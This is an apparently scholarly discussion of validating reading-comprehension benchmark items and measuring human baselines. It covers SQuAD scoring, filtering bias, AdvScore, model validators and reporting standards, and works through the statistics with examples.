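Joren and colleagues used their 115 difficult cases to test how well the presence of the gold answer predicts that a text is sufficient. The prediction was correct in 81% of cases. The published rates imply that 54 texts contained the gold answer and that 7 of these were insufficient. Another 15 texts were sufficient without containing it. Searching for the gold answer is therefore a reasonable first filter, but it produces both false positives and false negatives.

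When a passage doesn't answer the question, a reader who searches all of it and a reader who gives up after the first sentence both leave a blank, and both are marked correct. For an answerable question, the span a reader selects is at least some evidence of how they reached the answer. Asking readers what information is missing would provide similar evidence for unanswerable questions, and would also show whether they had noticed a false presupposition.

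### What each account can decide

| | Semantic | Reference judge | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text support the gold answer? | Yes, once B and the standard are fixed | Yes, if the judge is reliable | Only indirectly |
| Should the change alter the answer? | Yes | Yes, by comparing two labels | Only if people label both versions |
| Can ordinary readers find the answer? | No | Not if the judge is ideal | Yes |
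| How should readers treat damaged text? | Needs an added rule | As the judge does | As most validators do |
| Can researchers apply it to hundreds of real items? | Only after formalizing each one | Only with a real judge | Yes |

The best defence of the procedural account is that the other two also depend on human judgement. Groenendijk and Stokhof test a theory of questions partly by whether it fits our intuitions about when a statement resolves a question. If a formal analysis and a hundred careful readers disagreed about an ordinary English passage, most people would suspect the analysis. The reference judge depends on human judgement too, because in practice the judge is a panel of people following a procedure.

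The procedure also suits many robustness tests, whose purpose is to find changes that cause errors in a model but not in people. If most readers miss an answer that requires four scattered facts, missing it is not a weakness specific to the model. Excluding that item is then a reasonable choice about what to test, even though its gold answer is right.

This defence works when people fail a sound item, but not when they pass an unsound one. If two hurried readers select "Denver" from a sentence stating that Denver lost, they are wrong whatever the purpose of the test. Changing the pass rule also changes which items count as answerable, and we can show that one rule is better than another only if we already have an idea of what the check should measure.

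The procedure therefore works better as a measurement of answerability than as its definition. Having people answer questions measures recovery directly. Support needs a separate judgement, by someone who has the passage, a stated rule on background knowledge and enough time to look for competing answers. Joren and colleagues made such judgements for their 115 cases without consulting the gold answers or any model's responses. Doing the same for the 29 items that people failed in the Wikipedia-edit study would show which had wrong gold answers and which were merely hard.

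## Measuring human performance on the same questions

A validity check and a human baseline can use the same people, passages and questions, but the first tests the items and the second tests the people. In a validity check, researchers drop any item that too few people answer correctly. A human baseline is a particular group's score on a fixed set of items, for comparison with a model's score on the same set. If people average 60%, the baseline is 60%, whether the items they missed were faulty or merely hard.

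A study that takes both numbers from the same answers has a circular baseline.

### Filtering items by human success

Suppose three people answer 100 sound questions. All three get the 50 easy ones right, and each person has an even chance on each of the 50 hard ones. If the researchers keep only the questions that a majority answers correctly, they keep all the easy ones and about half the hard ones, or about 75 in total.

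| Whose score | All 100 questions | The 75 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A new person | 75% | 83.3% |
| The same three people, averaged | 75% | 91.7% |
| The same three people, by majority | 75% | 100% |

The 100% is uninformative because the filter removed every question that the majority missed. It would be 100% even if all three annotators had guessed. The 91.7% is too high because some hard questions passed the filter only through lucky guesses, which then count as correct answers. A new person's guesses had no effect on which questions were kept, but that person still scores 83.3% because the filter removed half of the hard questions.

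Using different people to filter the questions and to measure human performance, as Sugawara and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. The rest of the increase in the human score is legitimate if the discarded questions were faulty, but human success alone can't show that they were. Reporting the human score on the unfiltered set as well would at least show how much the filter raised it.

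Choosing items that models fail adds a second bias in the same direction. If a person and a model each get 80% of questions right, and we keep only the questions that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, the person scores 100% and the model 0%, although the two are equally good. The 181 valid cases in the Wikipedia-edit study were selected in this way, for both human success and model failure, so they can't show how far people are ahead.

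### One person, a majority or the best of several

Each SQuAD test question has at least three human answers. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human response and the others as gold answers. This gave an exact match of 77.0% and an F1 of 86.8% in the first release. The published human scores for SQuAD 1.1 are 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1.

Suppose that three workers answer a question, in order, with "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". The second worker's answer is used as the human answer and scored against the other two, so it gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.67. A majority vote would choose "monsoon trough" and score 1, as would the best of the three answers. Now suppose that a model also answers "movement of the monsoon trough". It scores 1, because all three workers' answers count as gold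 answers for a model. Leaving out the second answer when scoring models would remove this advantage.

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favor of an answer over a blank and a shorter answer over a longer one. They noted that the method used for SQuAD 1.1 had probably underestimated human performance. Human exact match was 86.9%, higher than on SQuAD 1.1, although SQuAD 2.0 was designed to be harder. The increase is probably due in part to voting and in part to the unanswerable questions, where a correct abstention always matches exactly. From SQuAD 1.1 to SQuAD 2.0, the best system's exact match fell from 78.6% to 63.4%, and the gap between it and humans grew from 3.7 points to 23.5. Most of that growth comes from the system's lower score, but 4.6 points come from the higher human score.

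Voting can matter much more than this. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and make independent mistakes, one person scores 80% on average, a majority of the five is right 94.2% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99.97% of the time.

Some tests deliberately use the best attempt. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems plan experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best result as the expert baseline. This is a sensible way to find out what a good researcher can achieve, but taking the best of several attempts also selects for luck. If attempts at a task follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two will average 5.6 points above a typical attempt, and the best of five will average 11.6 points above it.

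Comparing the model with an individual's score is appropriate for claiming that it reads better than a typical person, while claiming that no one in the group could match it calls for a comparison with the best attempt. Researchers should summarize the model's responses the same way as the human ones, so if five people vote, the model's response should be a vote over five samples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to justify their choice if they summarize human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model.

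### Claims of superhuman performance

By 2023 the best systems had passed the published human score on six of eight popular language benchmarks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues examined how researchers had obtained those human scores, mainly for SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. They concluded that claims of superhuman performance were not yet justified.

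Their most basic objection is that people and systems often answered different sets of questions. On SuperGLUE's version of BoolQ, systems answered the full test set, while people answered 100 questions, about 3% of it. The human score was 89.0%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, so the system's lead could easily be sampling error.

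Human performance was also measured differently from task to task. For BoolQ and five other tasks, workers practised on 30 examples, only those who scored at or above the median could continue, and five of them voted on each question. For a task about word meanings, the human score of 80.0% is an average of individual scores. This was one of the few tasks on which people still led, and a vote would probably have widened their 2.3-point lead.

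Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for one reading task to $23.75 an hour for the six tasks with a median cutoff, and one task had no published rate. SQuAD 1.1 paid $9 an hour and recommended answering five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. SQuAD 2.0 allowed a minute per question and paid 17.5 cents. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores, which is plausible, but they had no experiment to test it.

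They also found faulty gold answers. One item asks which factors change an object's motion, and its gold answers are true for "Mass of the object" and false for "The object's mass". A careful reader can get both right only by accident, but a model may get both right if it has learned a pattern in how the dataset's writers labelled such items. Faulty items can therefore lower the human score more than the model's, which is the opposite of the usual worry about robustness tests.

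Tedeschi and colleagues add that weak baselines don't show that people were ahead either. The systems they discuss are now old, and current models are far stronger, but a better model doesn't make a badly measured human score more accurate.

### Recruitment, practice and testing conditions

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues argued more broadly for rigor and transparency in human baselines. The best recent evidence on how much testing conditions matter comes from questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of such questions. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit.

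They then tested 120 people on 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or only after the image.

| Image shown | Question first seen | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
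| As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

These scores are from the 100 people tested online. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition, and six did in the last. On one benchmark, the difference between conditions was 24 points. Better conditions also made people agree more, raising the share of questions with unanimous answers from 21.6% to 44.8%. So a good part of the disagreement under the worst conditions was not about what the questions meant.

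A valid item can also look invalid if people fail it because of how they were tested. On one item from V\*, a test of small details in large images, 13 of 14 models of one type found the answer, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that such targets may be too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A validity check using this protocol would have rejected the item. On V\* as a whole, people scored 60.6% at best, compared with a published human score of 98.95%.

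A reading test involves similar choices, such as whether people see the question before the passage and whether they may reread. A study of images can't show how much each choice changes scores on text. But a five-point gap between people and a model is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the people had.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the model. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would suit SQuAD, whose passages are ordinary encyclopedia articles, better than a few university students or whichever crowdworkers are available.

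Even with the same instructions, people may be less prepared than systems for exact-match scoring. Systems trained on SQuAD 1.1 saw 87,599 examples and could learn how long its workers' answers tend to be. People were told to choose the shortest span, and most of their mismatches came from extra words. Practice with feedback would probably raise their exact-match scores without making them better readers.

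Specialist questions need participants with relevant expertise. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for the outcomes of scientific experiments, matched each participant's expertise to the subfield of the questions, and 74.4% of its participants had doctorates. They answered once unaided and again with background notes, to mirror the conditions for the models. The second human score is a little hard to interpret because participants had already considered each question once, while the models started afresh. *TasteVal* went further and paid its researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

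### Item response models

A percentage score treats all questions and all people alike. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and the properties of each question, such as its difficulty. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build AdvScore, a measure of whether a set of questions is harder for models than for people.

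Their model has two parameters for each question. The chance that a given person or model answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the ability of the person or model, and θ is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, γ, controls how quickly that chance changes with ability. If γ is 2, moving from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it raises the chance from 27% to 73%. If γ is 0.2, the same move raises it only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

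A program fits all these values together from the record of who got which question right. Low discrimination is a useful warning that a question may be unclear. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. If only one of these is the recorded answer, able people are hardly more likely to match it than less able people, and γ comes out close to zero. A hard but clear question might have the same percentage of right answers, but most of them would come from able people.

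### How AdvScore works

The calculation for each question has four steps.

1. **The margin, μ.** Take the people whose ability is above the human average and find their mean ability. Do the same for the models. Use the formula to predict each group's chance on the question, and subtract the models' chance from the people's.
2. **Disagreement, δ.** Take the people at least one standard deviation above the human average and predict each one's chance. δ is how far these chances lie from their mean, on average.
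3. **Informativeness, κ.** Add up how much information the question gives about ability across the whole scale. This requires an integral of γ²P(1 − P), but the integral simply equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).
4. **The score.** AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

A positive score means that the question favors people, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

An invented question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. The skilled people have a mean ability of 1.0, and the skilled models have a mean ability of 0.6. The people's predicted chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73.1%, and the models' is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55.0%, so μ is 0.181. Three experts with abilities of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 have chances of 80.2%, 90.0% and 95.3%. The mean absolute deviation of these chances, δ, is 0.055. With γ at 2, κ is 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865. The score is 0.181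 / 1.055 × 1.865 = 0.32.

Sung and colleagues applied the measure to their own dataset, AdvQA, and to three others.

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | Disagreement (δ) | Informativeness (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

AdvQA, with 182 questions, favors people the most. Bamboogle's questions, such as one asking for the capital of the second largest US state by area, each combine two facts. Its negative score means the skilled models did better than the skilled people.

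### Which people and which models

For AdvQA, the human participants were 165 crowdworkers and eight teams of three or four trivia experts, who competed in live tournaments. For Bamboogle, they were 165 crowdworkers. The models were much the same for all four datasets, ranging from a 2020 retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

The difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore be partly due to who answered the questions. The score of a team of trivia experts who can confer is already something like the best of several individual scores, and Bamboogle had no such teams. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one Bamboogle participant answered "No idea" and GPT-4 answered James Cameron, which a trivia team would surely have known. These questions also come without a passage, so they measure what people know as well as how they reason, and a result about crowdworkers' knowledge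 doesn't carry over to reading comprehension.

The researchers also dropped questions that players in the AdvQA tournaments criticized as ill-posed. This is less circular than dropping the questions players missed, though players may be more likely to complain about a question they got wrong.

Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. AdvQA's score fell least. TrickMe started as the most adversarial, but its score fell sharply. The scores for Bamboogle and FM2 have been negative since 2022. Models have improved so much since 2024 that AdvQA's score may well be negative now.

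### What the score cannot detect

A limitation of AdvScore, hard to notice from its formula, is that the sign of the score depends on whether people or models have the higher mean ability, and not on the individual question. Each question has one difficulty, shared by people and models, and the fitting method keeps γ positive, so the group with the higher mean ability has the higher predicted chance of a correct answer on every question in the dataset.

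The published results mostly fit this. Every AdvQA question has a positive score. Sung and colleagues list one exception, an FM2 question with a small positive margin in a dataset that is negative on average, which the formula would not produce from a single pair of mean abilities. In Bamboogle, 45% of people but only 17% of models knew the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, yet the question scores −0.365. Sung and colleagues present such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A simpler explanation is that the statistical model cannot represent a question that is unusually hard for machines, as adversarial questions are supposed to be. Giving each question separate difficulties for people and for models would solve the problem, but ten models are too few to estimate them well.

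The penalty for ambiguity is also weak. δ cannot exceed 0.5, so it can reduce a score by at most a third. On a truly ambiguous question, where γ is close to zero, every expert has a predicted chance near 50% and δ is also close to zero. Such a question still gets a low score, but only because its margin is close to zero.

One AdvQA question asks for the color of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, which contains several colors. Although 67% of people and 8% of models answered it correctly, it scores only 0.188. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score to ambiguity, but the question's δ of 0.106 lowers the score by less than 10%. The score is low mainly because the fitted margin, which is about 0.11 when calculated backwards from the score, is much smaller than the raw gap of 0.58 between people and models.

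AdvScore is therefore more useful for comparing whole datasets, with the same people and models, than for deciding which items to keep.

### Questions that ordinary readers cannot answer

If a question requires a chemist's knowledge, we can't judge its gold answer from the fact that two students failed it. The usual solution is to recruit experts, and often to show them the gold answer instead of asking them to find it. This saves time and may be the only option for very hard questions. *UQ* (2025) is an extreme case because it gives models questions that nobody has solved. Other models screen the answers, and experts check those that pass. Experts had checked 91 of the 144 questions with an answer that passed the screening, and there were too few experts to check the rest.

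People accept a supplied answer more readily than they would produce it. Researchers can measure this by mixing in some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong. If a is the share of all answers that experts accept, r the share of known right answers they accept, and w the share of known wrong answers they accept, then

share truly right = (a − w) / (r − w)

Suppose that experts accept 88% of a test's gold answers, 95% of a set of answers known to be right, and 25% of a set of planted wrong answers. The estimated share of gold answers that are right is then (0.88 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 90%. If the experts accepted 60% of the planted errors, the same 88% would mean that only 80% of the gold answers were right. The planted errors have to be as plausible as real ones, or w, the measured rate at which experts accept wrong answers, will be too low.

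### Models as validators

Models can check thousands of items cheaply, including ones that few people could answer. Their weakness is that they approve too much.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether labels were valid. All 14 correctly accepted about 58% of the valid labels. All 14 correctly rejected only 2% of the invalid labels, and all 14 wrongly accepted 26% of them. If 10% of a dataset's labels were invalid, all 14 models would approve valid labels making up 52.2% of the dataset and invalid labels making up 2.6%. About 4.7% of the unanimously approved labels would then be invalid, roughly half the original rate.

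*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared models with human judges on pairs of sentences, one of which is supposed to be grammatical. In BLiMP, an English set, human judgements left 5.5% of the pairs in doubt, but a panel of models flagged only 1.7%. Even if every flag was correct, the panel caught less than a third of the doubtful pairs. Six of the seven model validators were worse at finding these pairs than a single human judge. The validators' high agreement with people means little, because a validator that approved every pair would agree with them on 94.5%.

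Models that rated the sentences instead of choosing between them had the opposite problem and flagged between 5.4% and 23.2% of the good pairs. These are judgements about grammar, so the rates may differ for reading comprehension. But any test becomes easier for models if models decide which items stay, which is the risk the title describes. Filtering by human success is circular in the same way.

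Larger panels help less than one would expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 of the ChaosNLI items that come from MNLI, and used the majority of 100 human judgements as the right answer. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. The same measure gave 5.8 for the human annotators. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best single member's was 71.8%.

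When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method and other ways of weighting votes closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some of the answers counted as errors here may not be wrong, because people disagree about many ChaosNLI items. But such items should make models disagree with each other too, and Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

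Other studies had similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges were not reliably correct when they agreed.

Tools can give a model evidence beyond its own judgment. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new test questions and uses web searches and Python code to find and verify the answers. The paper reports that a human evaluation confirmed the quality of the questions and the reliability of the automatic checking. Running code checks a sum much better than a vote does, but it cannot settle whether a passage implies an answer. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the responses, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps.

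For now, models are more useful for deciding what people should check first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for unusual patterns in many models' responses, ranks the questions by how suspicious they are, and gives experts the top of the list. The computation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions. No single way of ranking found every invalid question, so experts should also check a random sample from the rest of the list. If they find three faulty questions in a sample of 100, about 3% of the unflagged questions are probably faulty, though with a sample that small the true figure could be as high as 8% or 9%.

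## What must be published for a robustness claim to be checked

Researchers have to publish the records behind their figures, because figures like the 86% validity rate and the kappa of 0.77 that Wu and colleagues report don't show which items people failed, what they answered instead, or whether they would have failed the original versions too.

### Ten records and the errors they reveal

| Record | Error it can reveal |
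|---|---|
| Each annotator's raw answers | The gold answer is wrong, and several people independently gave the same better one |
| Instructions | Annotators followed a different rule from the one the paper describes |
| What validators saw | The original text or the gold answer made the task easier |
| Recruitment and pay | People failed because of haste or weak English |
| Pass rule | A lenient rule produced the high validity rate |
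| Adjudication | One person decided a large share of the items |
| Each annotator's pass rate | One annotator was much stricter or more careless than another |
| Clean-control results | Some items were faulty before the perturbation |
| Discarded items | Researchers removed items or answers that hurt the result |
| Dataset version | The validity rate comes from a different version of the test |

The raw answers are the most useful record, because anyone who has them can apply another pass rule, calculate each annotator's pass rate and measure agreement in several ways. The file needs one row per answer. The invented rows below use the Jacksonville question about World War I, as if the vandal had typed "World War I". The gold answer is "unanswerable".

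| Passage | Annotator | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | (blank) | 1 |
| Original | B | (blank) | 1 |
| Edited | C | rapid urban sprawl | 0 |
| Edited | D | rapid urban sprawl | 0 |

If people answer the original question correctly but two others give the same "wrong" answer to the perturbed version, someone should recheck the gold answer. A summary would just count this item as a failure, so the published file should include each person's answers. It should also distinguish deliberate blanks from skipped questions.

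Published files also help other people find mistakes. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) describe flaws in every experiment they had selected to run again. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system outputs, excluded participants or responses ad hoc, or misreported numbers. In an answerability check, a similar coding error could show validators the original passages instead of the perturbed ones. The validity rate would probably rise, and readers could not tell why from the paper alone.

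### How often researchers publish them

The large surveys cover human annotation and evaluation in general, not checks of perturbed questions, but both require many of the same records. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Among the papers with manual annotation, 60% described the labelling scheme, showed the interface or published the guidelines. About half (52%) reported agreement, and 18% estimated an error rate. For 46% of the labelled datasets, the paper did not make clear how the researchers combined several people's labels into one.

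About half of the papers that did report agreement gave the value without interpreting it, and ten did not clearly name the measure.

Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic, because the sample favors popular datasets from leading conferences. Only one person coded the papers, making repeated passes to catch errors, so the survey has no agreement figure.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, examined whether published human evaluations could be repeated. They started with 116 papers that had no prohibitive barrier, such as high cost or a need for doctors as evaluators. Only about 5% of these papers gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. The researchers then wrote to the authors up to three times and obtained what they needed for 20 papers.

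They also examined a random sample of 20 other papers, using only public information. The table compares the experiments in that sample with experiments from papers whose authors had helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (of 26 experiments) | Clear with authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Total number of participants | 14 | 23 |
| Type of participant | 14 | 26 |
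| Whether participants got instructions or worked examples | 3 | 23 |
| Whether participants had training | 1 | 24 |

These are different papers, so the columns don't measure exactly what the emails added. But they suggest that much of the missing information existed and the authors hadn't published it. The share of papers with the necessary materials was also 5% in the random sample, which Belz and colleagues treat as confirmation. But that is only one paper in 20, so the true share could be as high as about 25%.

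Having the details doesn't guarantee that a repeated evaluation will give the same result. Belz and colleagues collected earlier attempts to repeat human evaluations. Five of these compared system rankings, and the order changed at least partly in all five. Most of these evaluations asked people to rate generated text for qualities such as fluency. The simplest task, a choice between two labels, reproduced well, so answerability checks may be more repeatable than ratings.

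Two surveys from 2026 find many of the same gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract reporting details for 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers often stated how researchers had recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they labelled, but often omitted training, language proficiency, pay, adjudication and agreement values, especially when people were evaluating a model's output. Reporting improved unevenly over the period.

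Even establishing what a paper reports is hard. In a study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, a language model agreed with a hand-made gold standard at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, and human coders agreed with each other at 0.585. Both are below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. The study also dropped 20 of the 61 papers chosen for the gold standard, either because coders could not settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because it had too many difficult ones.

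In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Even counting incomplete information, they found guidelines in only about half of the papers, and almost none reported calculating the necessary sample size.

### Datasheets and checklists

Researchers have designed several standard forms for this kind of information. Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, cover why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, and who maintains it. Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, focus on the language in a dataset and who its speakers and annotators were. Klie and colleagues found no form devoted to managing annotation quality as a whole.

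The human evaluation datasheet (HEDS) is closer to what a validity check needs. Its questions include the number of items and evaluators, the responses evaluators could give, and whether they judged each output by itself or against something else. A robustness study should add the perturbation settings and the clean control results, which matter only when each item has an original version.

The evidence that such forms change practice is weak. Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied a period that includes the introduction of the Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors complete for the main language-processing conferences. Reporting improved, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the checklist contributed. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in checklists themselves and reviewers rarely audit them. The gaps they found were in papers published after the checklist appeared.

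A requirement that is easy to verify can get nearly complete compliance. The same conferences began requiring a limitations section in late 2022, and Thaeprasit and colleagues found that only 95 of 15,944 later papers (0.60%) lacked a separate one. A conference could also require a file of raw validator answers. Reviewers would still have to check the file's contents, since a paper could include a file that is useless.

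### How many items to check

A validity rate x from n randomly chosen items has an approximate 95% interval of

x ± 1.96 √[x(1 − x) / n]

When Wu and colleagues compared synthetic perturbations, people answered 46% of the 50 style-transfer items correctly, which gives an interval of about 32% to 60%. People answered 28% of the items with added distractor sentences correctly, which gives an interval of about 16% to 40%.

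With 50 items per method, two methods must differ by about 19 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 18-point gap between these two is just below that. Nine of the 16 methods have rates between 56% and 68%, so we can infer very little from their order.

Suppose that researchers want to know whether one set of items is 80% valid and another 90%. They usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each set then needs about

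n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For 80% and 90%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 items per set. With 50 items per set, the study would detect the difference only about 29% of the time.

Using the same items for the clean control requires fewer checks. If 12% of items go from pass to fail after the perturbation and 2% go from fail to pass, validity falls by the same 10 points. About 110 items are then enough, which means 220 checks instead of 400, because each item is compared with its own clean version.

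Estimating a low fault rate precisely takes hundreds of items. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At a true error rate of 5%, 456 items give a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The median sample in the papers they surveyed was 200 items, and none of those papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

TACRED is a dataset for identifying relations between names in a text. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but later researchers inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the confidence interval for 6.7% of 300 random examples is only about 4% to 10%. The two groups more likely applied different standards, or one of them missed many errors. A larger sample would not have solved that problem, but publishing the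 instructions and the judgement on each example would help to explain it.

Validity rates have the same limitation. The interval accounts for which items were sampled but not for which annotators judged them, and two other students might have passed noticeably more or fewer of the same 50 questions.

### The records of the Wikipedia-edit study

| Record | In the paper | Missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|
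| Raw answers | None | All |
| Instructions | Full text | |
| What validators saw | Edited passage and question | Picture of the interface |
| Recruitment and pay | Students in the UK and China, 40 pence per item | How researchers found them, their level of English, time taken |
| Pass rule | Rules for matching spans and for the majority | How matching worked for yes/no questions |
| Adjudication | A third annotator answered disputed items | Number of disputed items |
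| Each annotator's pass rate | None | All |
| Clean control | None | Human answers from the original passages |
| Discarded items | Number of rejected items and the types of edit | The 29 rejected questions |
| Dataset version | Development sets of SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 | Wikipedia revision numbers and download date |

Wu and colleagues' reporting is better than average. They give the instructions word for word, whereas Belz and colleagues could establish whether participants had received any instructions in only 3 of 26 randomly chosen experiments. Wu and colleagues also break down the 29 rejected items by type of edit. Copy editing was involved in 48.3% of them, and the overall pattern resembled that of the other edits. But readers can't check whether 26 of these items were simply hard without seeing the questions.

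The paper links to a public repository and says it contains the code and the challenge dataset, which should help other researchers run models on the same passages. The paper doesn't say that the repository includes the annotators' answers.

Calculating kappa requires item-level scores, so publishing them should take little extra work. Only the clean control would require new answers from people.

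### A model report

A robustness result can include the most important figures in one paragraph. The numbers here are invented.

> Replacing the passages of 1,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions with edited versions lowered the model's accuracy from 90.0% to 84.0%. Two readers answered 200 of these questions, chosen at random, from the edited passage alone. A third reader answered the 14 questions on which their scores differed. By majority, 176 questions were valid (88%, 95% interval 83% to 93%). The first two readers passed 87% and 86% of the questions and agreed on 93% (kappa 0.70, interval 0.55 to 0.85). Different readers, under the same rules, passed 188 of the 200 originals (94%). On the 172 questions valid in both versions, the model lost 13 correct answers and gained 4, a net drop of 5.2 points (interval 0.6 to 9.9). The repository contains every answer, the instructions and both versions of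 each passage.

In the clean control, 6% of the questions failed before anyone edited the passages, so the edits account for a net loss of only six of the twelve points in validity. The model also lost accuracy on questions that people could answer both before and after the edits, which is the kind of weakness the test was designed to detect. The interval for that loss nearly reaches zero, so a firmer estimate would require checking more of the 1,000 items.

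### Cost, privacy and leakage

The check in the model report needs 800 answers, because two readers each answer both versions of 200 questions. At the 40 pence per item that Wu and colleagues paid, this would cost £320, plus a few pounds to resolve disagreements. Expert annotators would cost far more, and Klie and colleagues accept that researchers on a limited budget must weigh validation against labelling more data. For those researchers, a smaller check with an accurately reported confidence interval is reasonable.

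Leaving records out also costs money, which other people have to pay. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that they spent about €6,300 of staff time working out what 41 papers reported about 72 annotation tasks.

Publishing raw answers can compromise annotators' privacy. The answers can show that a particular person did badly, and in a study with three student annotators, colleagues may be able to guess who annotator B is. Researchers can replace names and platform account numbers with random labels, remove exact times, and describe the annotators' backgrounds only as a group. They should also ask for permission to publish before the work starts. Wu and colleagues told their annotators how they intended to use the annotations, obtained explicit consent, and collected no private information, but they don't report whether the consent covered releasing individual answers.

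A human answerability check requires few personal details about the annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect papers to report annotators' social and demographic backgrounds only when the task involves subjective or social judgements. For answerability, how well annotators read the language is more useful information.

Public test items can end up in a model's training data, which Wu and colleagues list as a possible problem for their own results. Withholding validators' answers to SQuAD questions offers little protection, because the questions and gold answers have been public for years. For a new test, researchers can publish scores by item number without the text, but outsiders then can't judge whether a gold answer is right.

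A better compromise is to split the test at random before anyone checks it. The researchers publish one part with every passage, answer and validator record, and keep the other part private for scoring models. Because the split is random, the validity rate of the public part also estimates the rate for the private part. Outsiders can inspect the kind of items in the test, and a model that has memorized the public ones gains no direct advantage on the rest.
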